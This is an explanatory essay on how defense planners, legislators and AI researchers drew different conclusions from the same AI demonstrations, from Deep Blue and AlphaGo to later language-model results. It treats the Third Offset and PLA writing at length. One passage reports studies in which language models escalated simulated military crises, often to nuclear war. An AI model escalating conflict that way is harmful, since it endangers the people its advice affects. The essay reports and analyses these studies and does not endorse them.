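# How defense establishments and AI researchers interpreted the same landmark AI demonstrations

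## The demonstrations and the people who interpreted them

A landmark demonstration is a public display of an AI system's ability that people outside the field notice and use as evidence about AI in general. An early example is the 1997 match in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, many people saw the match as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with human intelligence. Since then, AI systems have beaten champions at the board game Go, outflown a fighter pilot in a simulator, predicted the shapes of proteins, found flaws in widely used software and solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

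Defense establishments (armed forces, defense ministries, intelligence agencies, and the commissions and institutes that advise them) have followed these demonstrations closely, as have legislators and the researchers who build AI systems. These groups saw the same demonstrations but had different decisions to make afterwards, and they often drew different conclusions.

### The demonstrations

| Date | System or event | What happened |
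|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a six-game chess match |
| June 2005 | Freestyle chess tournament | Two amateurs with three computers beat teams of grandmasters who also had computers |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 at Go |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Ranked above 99.8% of active players of the strategy video game StarCraft II |
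| August 2020 | AlphaDogfight (DARPA) | An AI agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Predicted about two thirds of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Answered questions and helped with computer code in ordinary conversation |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Brought a Chinese startup's reasoning model close to the level of OpenAI's o1, by press accounts |
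| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI) | About 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time |

For most of these events, the organization that built the system or staged the contest also wrote the account everyone else relied on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the score in Seoul. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) is a press release from the Pentagon research agency that ran the dogfights. The public first learned of the flaws that Mythos Preview found from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 200 million people watched the match in Seoul, so the game scores are not in doubt. But whoever stages a demonstration usually picks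 the opponent, the rules and the wording of the announcement.

Outsiders checked some of the results more strictly. AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a competition in which about 100 teams predict protein shapes from chemical sequences alone and independent scientists mark the answers, according to the organizers' *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Navier–Stokes proof was formally checked in Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical arguments, as Quanta Magazine reported. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed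 by credit controversy* (2026) covers the dispute over credit that followed the proof.

Access also varied widely. Deep Blue never played again after its victory and went to the Smithsonian. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free from the day it launched. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its launch partners and about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. A colonel or senator could therefore test ChatGPT on a problem from work, but had to rely on other people's accounts of Mythos.

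### How the systems work

IBM's engineers, advised by grandmasters, wrote the rules Deep Blue used to judge a position, rather than having it learn by playing. Its 32 processors applied those rules to 200 million positions a second. That approach could not work for Go. The historian Hansen Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, puts the number of possible moves per turn at 38 in chess and 361 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 2 million sequences in chess and about 17 billion in Go.

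DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google owns, got around this with self-play, training a system by having it play many games against copies of itself. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, describe the steps. DeepMind first trained a neural network (a program that adjusts millions of internal connections as it learns from examples) on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led to wins. DeepMind also used those games to train a second network to estimate which side would win from any position. During a match, the first network narrowed the search to a few promising moves, and the second let AlphaGo evaluate them without playing each line out to the end. A later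 version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play.

Self-play suits games because a computer can play them far faster than people can and the rules determine who won. But it can go wrong even in games. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the problem of forgetting, in which an agent learns to beat its current self but loses the ability to beat an older one, like a rock-paper-scissors player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To address this, DeepMind trained a league of agents, some of which existed only to expose the main agent's weaknesses. AlphaStar also learned from human games first, because DeepMind judged that it had almost no chance of finding good strategies without them.

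Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which each player sees everything relevant about the current state of the board. StarCraft II hides much of the map, so a player has to scout and guess, and the 2019 version of AlphaStar saw the game through a camera view much as a human player does. This difference matters a good deal to soldiers. In the AlphaDogfight trials, the winning agent knew the exact state of both aircraft at every moment. Justin Mock, the event's co-host, pointed out to viewers that this never happens in a real theater of war (Aviation Today, 2020).

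The systems behind the events since 2022 are instead large language models, which learn to predict text. With further training, they can answer questions, write code and act as agents, carrying out a series of steps with software tools. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) took an existing language model and had people write sample conversations, then rank alternative answers from best to worst. A second model learned to imitate the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained ChatGPT to give answers that would rank highly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a related use of reinforcement learning, to improve the reasoning a model works through before answering. Many copies of a model worked together to produce the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the result about 88 hours after the first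 of them started.

AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas a language model accepts any request a person can type. Anyone who wondered in 2016 whether AlphaGo's abilities would carry over to logistics had to wait for a research team to build a new system, but ChatGPT's users could ask it a logistics question themselves. The answer might be wrong, and OpenAI warned at the launch that the model sometimes produced plausible nonsense.

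The freestyle tournament differs from the other entries in the table because the winner was not a machine. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were amateurs with modest chess ratings of 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600, who also had computers, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) recounts. Their win became a standard example of human-machine teaming, which means combining people and AI so that the pair does better than either alone. Chess players call such a pair a centaur.

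### Three groups and their decisions

To prepare for rivals, military planners have to decide what to buy, how to train and what an opponent may be able to do, years before any of it gets a real test. A demonstration can help them even when nobody expects to field the system shown. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the AlphaDogfight program, said the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots, since DARPA wanted pilots to trust an AI with close combat while they directed the wider battle. By that measure, the 5–0 score was useful mainly for its effect on the people watching.

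Planners in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), fit AI into a theory of how war develops. In this theory, war was first mechanized, based on engines and armor, and then informatized, based on sensors, networks and precision weapons. The PLA calls the next stage intelligentized warfare, in which AI is central. Someone who already holds this theory can interpret each new demonstration as a sign that the next stage is getting closer.

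Policymakers allocate money and write rules, and their questions about AI are broad. The remit that the US Congress gave the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), as listed in its *Final Report*, included national competitiveness, keeping a technological lead, investment in research, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, and data standards. A single Go match cannot settle any of these questions, but legislators have to vote on budgets before the evidence is complete. The commission began sending recommendations in 2019, well before its final report, because it judged that AI was moving too fast to wait.

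Researchers judge the method behind a demonstration, asking whether it works, why it works and where else it might work. Silver and Hassabis report that before AlphaGo played any professional, their team ran it against the best existing Go programs, and it won all but one of 500 games. The public hardly noticed that tournament, but for a specialist it was in some ways better evidence than the five-game match in Seoul, because 500 games measure a system's strength more reliably.

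The three groups overlap. The NSCAI's 15 commissioners included technologists, business executives and academics as well as national security professionals. The AI Security Institute is a government body whose staff do technical research. China's military literature also has writers from different backgrounds. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 written by PLA officers and researchers, defense industry engineers and academics.

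Views also differ within each group. CSET found some Chinese defense experts who saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and many who worried that the PLA was behind or that untrustworthy systems could kill civilians or escalate a war. Researchers have long argued over whether progress in games leads to progress on other problems. Hsu cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1990 that general intelligence has to come from contact with the physical world, and contrasts this with DeepMind's confidence that its game-playing methods would be useful in science. The NSCAI's 15 members reached consensus on their report, but their individual views may have differed from it.

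### Four kinds of claim

A person can be right about one implication of a demonstration and wrong about another, so it helps to consider each claim separately. Interpretations of AlphaGo included both correct and mistaken claims.

A task claim is the claim that a system can do the task shown under the conditions shown. For AlphaGo, the claim was that it could beat one of the world's best players in a five-game match, not that it was unbeatable. Lee won the fourth game with a move that DeepMind estimated a human would play one time in 10,000.

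A transfer claim is the further claim that the same method will work on other tasks. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis called their methods general purpose and hoped that they would one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease. A military planner might claim that the method behind AlphaGo can plan an operation. That is a much bigger step than it may look, because commanders, unlike AlphaGo, never see the whole situation and cannot learn from thousands of practice wars against themselves.

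A pace claim is a claim that the demonstration shows how fast AI is advancing. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a computer victory over a top Go professional to take at least another ten years, though they did not say which experts. After the match, Google also made a more cautious pace claim, that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off. Both claims can be true, because AI can be ahead of schedule on Go and still far from general intelligence.

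Strategic claims are claims that a demonstration changes the balance between states or requires them to respond. The best-known one about AlphaGo comes from the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called its victories a "Sputnik moment" for China and its neighbors, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen made the same comparison about DeepSeek-R1, this time with the United States as the country facing the shock (Fortune, 2025).

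### Scoring a claim

Scoring a claim means recording it with its date, stating what would count as success and by when, and then checking what happened. Lee Sedol's claim about his match against AlphaGo is easy to score this way. When the match was announced in January 2016, he said he was confident that he could win, and he lost it that March.

Most claims are harder to check. In 2016, people hoped AlphaGo's methods would help with disease, but nobody set a deadline or defined which methods they meant. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, presented AlphaFold 2 as a breakthrough that followed from AlphaGo. But according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, not by playing against itself. If "the same method" means deep neural networks in general, AlphaFold 2 counts as a success for the transfer claim. If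 it means self-play combined with search, AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements, is a better candidate. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design.

Dating each statement also helps separate forecasts from hindsight. In 2026, Hassabis wrote that he knew the moment AlphaGo won in Seoul that the technology was ready to speed up scientific discovery. The company's message in the month of the match was more cautious, and only that message can count as a forecast.

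Strategic claims also require evidence of cause. If a government raises its AI budget a year after a famous match, the timing fits the claim, but ministers could have decided on the increase before the match.

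## Why one demonstration supports different beliefs

Two people can agree on everything that happened in a demonstration and still disagree about what it implies. Strategists have worried about this since the early years of the atomic bomb, because a government that demonstrates a new weapon needs to know what its rivals will conclude.

### Why states show what they have

In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an article from the early 1950s, the American nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie separated displays of what a state intends from displays of what it can do. Displays of intent carry more political risk. Showing a new weapon usually avoids that risk but gives away information. Brodie's extreme example was Hiroshima, which revealed that the atomic bomb existed, the most important secret about it.

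In *Credibility Controversies* (2021), Evan Braden Montgomery draws on his 2019 article *Signals of Strength* to explain why states accept that disadvantage. A state has separate reputations for resolve and strength. The usual ways of reassuring allies, such as public statements, arms sales and visible deployments, mostly address doubts about resolve. To address doubts about its strength, a state has to succeed in relevant operations, rehearse them in exercises, run experiments with new technology, or release information about secret systems. Montgomery thinks this is sometimes worth doing even if it sacrifices an advantage in a future war.

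If a state only announces that it can find an enemy's submarines, without showing how, the enemy will probably not believe it, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine. A demonstration is more convincing because it is harder to fake. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, add that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability when the rival would struggle to counter it.

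Observers must also decide whether a display is relevant to the fight they care about. Many scholars argued that the failed American counterinsurgency in Afghanistan revealed little about how the United States would fight China. Montgomery replied that analysts and officials often cite combat experience, much of it gained in Afghanistan, as an American advantage over China. If that experience is relevant to a war with China, the failures might be too. By the same reasoning, an analyst who treats a Go win as evidence about war planning should also become less confident when a Go program fails.

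How an audience reads a demonstration also depends on its own situation. Brodie thought a fast, long-range American bomber would alarm Moscow, but a revolutionary American submarine might have the opposite effect, because the Soviets could hope to copy it and had more use for submarines. He also warned that every display reaches a second audience, and that a weapon meant to frighten a rival may frighten allies even more. DARPA wanted the AlphaDogfight trials to win over American pilots, but Chinese officers could follow the result too.

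Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, ask when a state should reveal a new technology in the middle of a crisis. They work at the Futures Lab of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Their answer comes from a formal model, a mathematical description of how two sides choose their moves. An aggressor and a defender compete over something neither wants to share, and neither knows how strong the other really is. The model gives a state three reasons to reveal:

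- To substitute for force. A state that is much stronger than its rival realizes can correct the rival's estimate without a fight. The rival has to notice the display and recalculate.
- To reduce risk. When the two sides are about equal and the rival is gambling, perhaps because its leaders face losses at home, a display can make them reconsider. This takes good intelligence about those leaders.
- To compensate for weakness. A state that is doing badly in another war may show off new technology to offset the bad impression. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to do this more than the United States because of its performance in Ukraine.

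These choices make sense under the model's assumptions. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the model mostly with hypothetical crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which don't establish that governments behave this way. The model also doesn't fit most landmark AI demonstrations well, because IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI were companies with commercial and scientific reasons to publicize their results.

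Observers do face the problem described in the model, though. A state may reveal a weapon because others underestimate its strength or because it wants to seem stronger than it is. Observers can't tell which from the display alone, so they rely on what they already believed.

### Hype periods and trust gaps

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a theory of where those earlier beliefs come from, based on comparing how well people think a technology works with how well it actually works. People overestimate the technology in a hype period, underestimate it in a trust gap, and judge it roughly correctly in a state of calibration.

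A period of hype does the most harm when an organization puts the technology into use. People who trust a machine too much stop looking for its mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz's examples include the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, which resulted from false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested American military cadets for both too much and too little trust in AI.

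Accidents and disappointments then lower expectations, often while the technology is still improving, and a trust gap opens. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the army's performance. Training and experience eventually bring beliefs closer to reality, although Horowitz notes that an accident can also turn a bureaucracy against a technology altogether. A small trust gap may even be useful in a missile-warning system, because operators with some doubts will keep checking it.

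Horowitz describes the cycle within a community, and different communities can be at different points in it at the same time. A general who has only seen AI succeed might be in a hype period, while a researcher who has spent years on failed planning systems might be in a trust gap. If they watch the same match and disagree about it, much of their disagreement will come from what each had seen before.

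The cycle is a rough guide. Horowitz calls it notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a hype period. The cycle is also much easier to apply in hindsight, because someone watching a demonstration doesn't know how effective the technology is at other tasks.

The speed of AI progress makes this even harder. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. Nine years later, AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Someone who complained about AI hype in 2017 could have judged that year's systems correctly and still badly underestimated progress over the next decade.

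### A worked example

Two careful people can draw different conclusions from the same Go match. Suppose a strategist and a researcher both think there is a 10% chance that AI will out-plan a military staff within five years. Then a program beats a Go champion.

Each of them needs to estimate the chance of a Go win if the hypothesis is true and the chance if it is false. Both put the first at 80%, since AI that is close to out-planning a military staff would probably be good at Go already. The strategist puts the second at 20%, thinking that a program this good at Go would be surprising if AI were nowhere near planning operations. The researcher puts it at 65%, because Go has fixed rules and perfect information, so a program could master it and still be hopeless at planning a campaign.

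Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines these estimates with the starting 10%:

- Strategist: (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%
- Researcher: (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.665, or about 12%

Of 1,000 imagined worlds, the hypothesis is true in 100, and 80 of those have a Go win. Among the 900 worlds where the hypothesis is false, the strategist expects 180 Go wins and the researcher expects 585. A win is weaker evidence for a reader who expects more wins in the worlds where the hypothesis is false.

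A loss would also have lowered the strategist's estimate more, to about 3%, compared with 6% for the researcher. The strategist considered the match a serious test of the hypothesis, while the researcher considered it barely a test.

Real observers also hold different beliefs before a demonstration. A PLA planner who already expects intelligentized warfare might give the hypothesis a 30% probability before the match. Even with the researcher's low opinion of Go as evidence, this planner ends up at about 35%, higher than the strategist. So how confident someone sounds after a demonstration is a poor guide to how much it persuaded them.

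### Why the same belief can lead to different actions

Defense planners also have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that being unprepared for AI planners would do nine times as much harm as preparing needlessly. If p is the probability that preparation will be needed, the expected harm is 9p from waiting and 1 − p from preparing. Preparing has the lower expected harm whenever p is above 10%. A defense planner who fully accepts the researcher's 12% estimate should therefore prepare.

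| Cost of being unprepared, compared with preparing needlessly | Prepare if the probability is above | At 12% | At 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | Prepare | Prepare |
| 4 times | 20% | Wait | Prepare |
| 2 times | 33% | Wait | Wait |

A planner may start a program after a Go match and still agree completely with a researcher who thinks the match proved very little.

The example conveniently sets the starting probability at 10%, exactly the first threshold, so even weak evidence tips the decision. If being unprepared were 19 times as bad as preparing needlessly, the threshold would be 5%, and the planner should have started preparing before the match. A speech that gave the match as the reason for the program would then be wrong.

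Someone can even oppose a technology because it might work, if its success would harm their interests. Brodie recounts that in 1805 a British admiral, Lord St Vincent, complained about his government's support for Robert Fulton's submarine experiments. Britain already commanded the seas, so a successful submarine would mostly help its enemies.

Preparing can also change what a rival does, which the simple calculation ignores. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race to field a powerful and dangerous military technology. It finds that information about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, because states that discover a wide gap can compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level may sacrifice safety to win. In practice, a planner can also begin with a cheap study instead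 of choosing between full preparation and none.

### How the design changes the evidence

The researcher's 65% rested on two features of Go, its fixed rules and its perfect information. Other design choices can also make a success more or less likely when the broader claim is false. Six are worth checking:

- Simplified rules. A Go program always knows which moves are legal and who has won. In a war, the two sides may not even agree on what counts as winning.
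- Information given to the system. AlphaStar, which had to scout, provides better evidence about decisions made with missing information than the AlphaDogfight agent, which had perfect information.
- Choice of opponent. Beating Lee Sedol is stronger evidence than beating an amateur. Claude Mythos Preview completed its simulated network attack against no active defenders, which leaves open how it would do against a security team that fights back.
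- Blind or staged testing. CASP is a blind test. In a staged demonstration, the developer can choose a problem that it already knows the system can solve.
- Selective publication. If a company announces successes and stays quiet about failures, outsiders will overestimate how often the system works.
- Open or restricted access. With restricted access, outsiders cannot look for failures that the developer left out, as ChatGPT's users could.

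Selective publication can considerably weaken the evidence. Suppose the strategist learns that the company had tried five games, all as hard as Go, and would have announced any win. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one win is almost 100% if the hypothesis is true and about 67% if it is false. The strategist should then assign the hypothesis a probability of about 14%, not 31%.

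Announcing a test in advance helps prevent people from drawing different conclusions from it. 38 North's *How Might North Korea Test an ICBM?* (2017) notes that people tend to call their demonstrations tests to make a failure look less serious. Kim Jong Un gave up some of that protection and put North Korea's credibility at stake by announcing a missile test beforehand. DeepMind took a similar risk because the public knew about its match against Lee Sedol about six weeks before it began.

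Restricted access can mislead insiders too. Before the Second World War, Britain kept Asdic, its device for detecting submarines, so secret that there was no general discussion of its limits. Brodie argues that this secrecy encouraged the British to rely on Asdic too heavily and to neglect building destroyers and convoy escorts.

A poor test can also make AI look worse than it is. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes this argument in *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), which criticizes studies in which unmodified language models escalated simulated crises unpredictably, often to nuclear war. Its writers ran a counter-study and found that simple instructions, such as telling the model to be cautious, significantly reduced the escalation. They conclude that the earlier tests were too far from responsible military use to justify the alarm. The criticism is fair, but a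 model whose aggression depends so much on a short instruction is not especially reassuring either. The article recommends that the Pentagon build its own technical team to evaluate vendors' claims instead of relying on demonstrations.

### Where the theory falls short

Both readers in the worked example know how the demonstration worked, but many people hear only the score. A minister who never learns that the dogfight agent had perfect information cannot allow for it, and may express the same view as the strategist without having considered whether that matters.

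Even people who have the facts may not use them. Prussia had adopted the needle gun, an early breech-loading rifle, by 1851, and used it in 1864 while fighting alongside Austria against Denmark. The Austrians had every chance to see its advantages but failed to adopt it, and two years later Prussia used it to help defeat them at Sadowa. Brodie attributes Austria's failure to bureaucratic obtuseness. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organization, found that during the Cold War each side watched the other's nuclear exercises but misjudged both its capabilities and its intentions.

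Some displays are deliberately misleading. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) suggests that the United States could reveal abandoned projects to lure a rival into spending money on technological dead ends, or hint at weapons that do not exist. It also advises some skepticism about Chinese and Russian capabilities that look too good to be true. An observer can account for deception in the arithmetic by raising the probability of an impressive display when the claim behind it is false, but has little basis for choosing that probability.

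Institutions also have reasons to cite a demonstration that are unrelated to their beliefs. Jensen and colleagues write that political leaders and rival factions tend to seize on any threat report that supports their position, and that bureaucracies tend to exaggerate threats. Companies competing for Pentagon contracts have an obvious interest in strong transfer claims, and the CFR article criticizes vendors that promise to replace intelligence analysts right away. An air force that already wanted autonomous aircraft had good reason to mention AlphaGo in its next budget request, regardless of whether its officers considered Go good evidence. Private assessments and statements that go against the speaker's own interests are therefore better evidence of belief than budget speeches.

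## What officials and researchers wrote after the chess and Go matches

Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official from 2014 to 2017, thought the victory of two amateurs with three PCs in the 2005 freestyle chess tournament was "a bigger deal" than Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. At a defense conference in California in November 2015, he said of Deep Blue's win, "Everybody thought that was a big deal," as Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* reported.

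### Chess and the Third Offset Strategy

Work was leading the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort to counter the growing strength of China and Russia with new technology and new ways of fighting. The name refers to two earlier U.S. efforts to offset the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with precision-guided weapons and stealth from the mid-1970s.

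In California, Work complained that people working on military AI were biased toward replacing humans with machines. He pointed out that automated systems run on old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. He used the freestyle tournament as an example of people and computers doing well together, with a human making the final decision. This arrangement also suited officers who were uneasy about letting machines decide to use lethal force.

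He told the chess story again a month later. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), the transcript of that speech, he listed five technologies that the strategy would build on:

- Learning machines, which would find warning signs in intelligence data and respond to attacks too fast for people to handle.
- Human-machine collaboration, in which computers help people make better decisions. Work's examples were the 2005 tournament and the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which shows the pilot a processed picture of everything around the aircraft.
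- Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons for infantry.
- Human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together, as the Army's Apache helicopters and Gray Eagle drones already did.
- Semi-autonomous weapons that share data over a network and keep working under cyberattack and jamming.

Work used chess only as an example of human-machine collaboration. For cyberattacks and fast missiles, he wanted machines that could respond without waiting for a person. He cited Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically identifies incoming rockets that will land harmlessly and can be ignored.

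Work's account made the amateurs' win sound like stronger evidence than it was. He said they had beaten "a field of supercomputers and grandmasters," but left out that the grandmasters had computers too. The tournament showed that the amateurs used their computers better than a stronger player did, which is a useful lesson for an army. It could not show how much a human adds to a good chess program.

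Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence agencies' research arm, went much further at another defense conference, saying that a mediocre player with a mediocre chess computer could beat any grandmaster and any top chess computer, according to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015). One tournament can't support a claim about every opponent, and later chess results tested it.

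The tournament probably illustrated the strategy more than it inspired it. By the fall of 2014, a year before the California speech, Work had set up the groups that developed the Third Offset. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, found that his ideas were unpopular in the Pentagon at first, and that his team deliberately used stories about the earlier offsets to win support. A short, surprising story about two amateurs would have been useful for this too. Gentile and colleagues also found that the plan's leaders disagreed about how central AI was. Work often named AI and autonomous vehicles as the key technologies, but he and others sometimes said any technology would do if it came with a new way of fighting.

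In December, Work said that members of a Pentagon advisory board believed AI had reached an inflection point, "even though we are unable to scientifically prove it." He expected the next budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five ideas were sound.

### Elkus's criticism and Work's later view

Adam Elkus, a doctoral student in computational social science, assessed the plan soon afterwards in *Man, the Machine, and War*, published by War on the Rocks. He agreed that teaming might get the best out of both people and machines, since replacing people completely often creates new problems. He also noted that the idea was much older than freestyle chess. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had proposed a "man–computer symbiosis" in 1960, with battle planning as one of its intended uses.

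Elkus doubted the Pentagon could make it work. The AI systems of the time were narrow and often brittle, meaning they failed outside the conditions they were built for, and the people supervising them would also make mistakes. Each half of the team would have to learn how the other "thinks," and bureaucratic inertia could stop the effort before that happened. A soldier may have only seconds to consider a program's suggestion, compared with minutes for a chess player, and has much more to lose than a game if the advice is bad.

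He also questioned whether teaming would give the United States a lasting advantage, since companies were developing most of the technology and China and Russia could adopt it too. Work accepted that rivals would copy the technology but thought the advantage could come from people. He guessed that authoritarian governments, which don't trust their own soldiers, would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions," as he said the Soviets had. In that case, Americans who had grown up with technology in a democracy would have the edge. He called this a hypothesis, and outsiders could soon check it against Chinese military writing.

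By May 2017 Work had gone further, telling an AI conference that he was starting to believe AI would change the nature of war, according to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*. Military theorists usually think technology changes how people fight but not the nature of war, which in the tradition of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz consists of a clash of wills, fear, uncertainty and chance. Work asked what would happen to fear if much of the fighting took place between unmanned systems. Learning machines might also give ordinary commanders the instinctive grasp of a battle that Clausewitz thought only great ones had.

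Work still expected much uncertainty. He said analysts could guess what a new Russian tank could do by watching it cross Red Square, but would learn how good an enemy's AI was only by fighting it. If so, public displays, including matches, reveal less about AI than about older weapons. He also said that nobody had yet seen how large numbers of narrow AI systems would interact across a network. He still wanted humans to choose the targets. *War Without Fear* mentions neither chess nor Go, although AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie that month.

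### Go and command in the PLA

The day after the first game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Science and Technology Daily (2016), the newspaper of China's science ministry, wrote that a computer victory at Go would raise hopes for other human-level abilities that still looked out of reach. It said this would be the most valuable result of the match, whoever won.

The same newspaper also reported AlphaGo's failure in the fourth game. Its correspondent in Seoul, Tai (2016), wrote that Lee thought for 20 minutes before playing his 78th move. AlphaGo replied with a move that it estimated had a better than 70% chance of winning, but its position then collapsed. Players watching from the study room joked that the computer had crashed. DeepMind's team told reporters that Lee's move had exposed flaws in the program. Anyone in the PLA who read the newspaper that week could therefore have known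 that AlphaGo could badly overestimate its chances of winning.

Some Chinese scientists treated the result as the start of a new era. In *From AlphaGo to Parallel Intelligence* (2016), an AI researcher wrote that the match had persuaded more people that intelligent technology was beginning a new age, after those of industrial and information technology. The PLA's theory of mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare has the same three stages, so the sequence was familiar to civilians as well as the military. The neuroscientist Yang Xiongli was more guarded in *围棋“人机大战”的启示* ("Lessons from the Go match between human and machine", 2016), published in the same journal issue. Yang saw no need for alarm but wanted people to start preparing for intelligent machines, including their possible harmful tendencies.

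The PLA soon held a workshop on AlphaGo and military command decision-making. *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a summary in April 2016, the month after the match. Officers and military scholars were therefore discussing Go and command more than a year before the Chinese government published its national AI plan in July 2017.

Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, brought this discussion to American readers. In *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), she wrote that the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but that a game had influenced its thinking about AI. Her longer study, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), describes high-level seminars on the match. Influential PLA strategists concluded that AI could do analysis and planning comparable to those needed in war, and might outdo the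 human mind. One Chinese commentary compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

This claim of transfer from Go to military command rests on an analogy between the roles of player and commander. Both weigh attack against defense and one area against another, but the analogy in the commentary doesn't cover the information each has.

The PLA also had its own reasons to want AI in its headquarters. It had no recent combat experience and struggled to make its training realistic, so simulation was attractive. Its commanders liked to keep decisions at the top and often distrusted their subordinates. Chinese researchers had already studied Deep Green, a DARPA program from the 2000s that aimed to predict how a battle would develop and suggest options to the commander. The Joint Staff Department, under China's top military body, called for using AI's "tremendous potential"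 in command and planning. Kania thought the habit of centralizing could either encourage or discourage the use of AI, since leaders who won't trust junior officers may not trust a machine either.

Some PLA thinkers went on to predict a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow. Commanders would then have to move from approving each action, which militaries call being "in the loop," to supervising and stepping in when needed, which they call being "on the loop." Otherwise, they would lose to an enemy whose machines acted without waiting for approval.

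The Go match was poor evidence for the singularity argument, which depends on speed. AlphaGo showed that a machine could make better decisions than a champion in a game that let the champion spend 20 minutes on one move. Air and missile defense supports the argument better, because engagements there are already too short for much human deliberation.

Kania was careful not to overstate how widely PLA officers shared these views. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no consensus on its role in war, and some military writers warned that AI was not "all powerful."

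Her evidence on Work's hypothesis about authoritarian armies was mixed. PLA writers discussed taking humans out of some decisions more openly than American officials did. But Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine, which is close to what Work wanted. The PLA had also followed the Third Offset closely and borrowed much of its vocabulary for human-machine teams from American writing. So Work's reading of a chess tournament may have influenced Chinese thinking about AI alongside AlphaGo.

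### What researchers concluded from Go

In 2016 DeepMind called AlphaGo's methods general purpose, while Google cautioned that general intelligence was still far off. Computer Go specialists Lee, Wang and colleagues (2016) focused more on the game itself. In *Human vs. Computer Go*, they called the match a historic achievement for their field and looked ahead to people and computers learning Go together.

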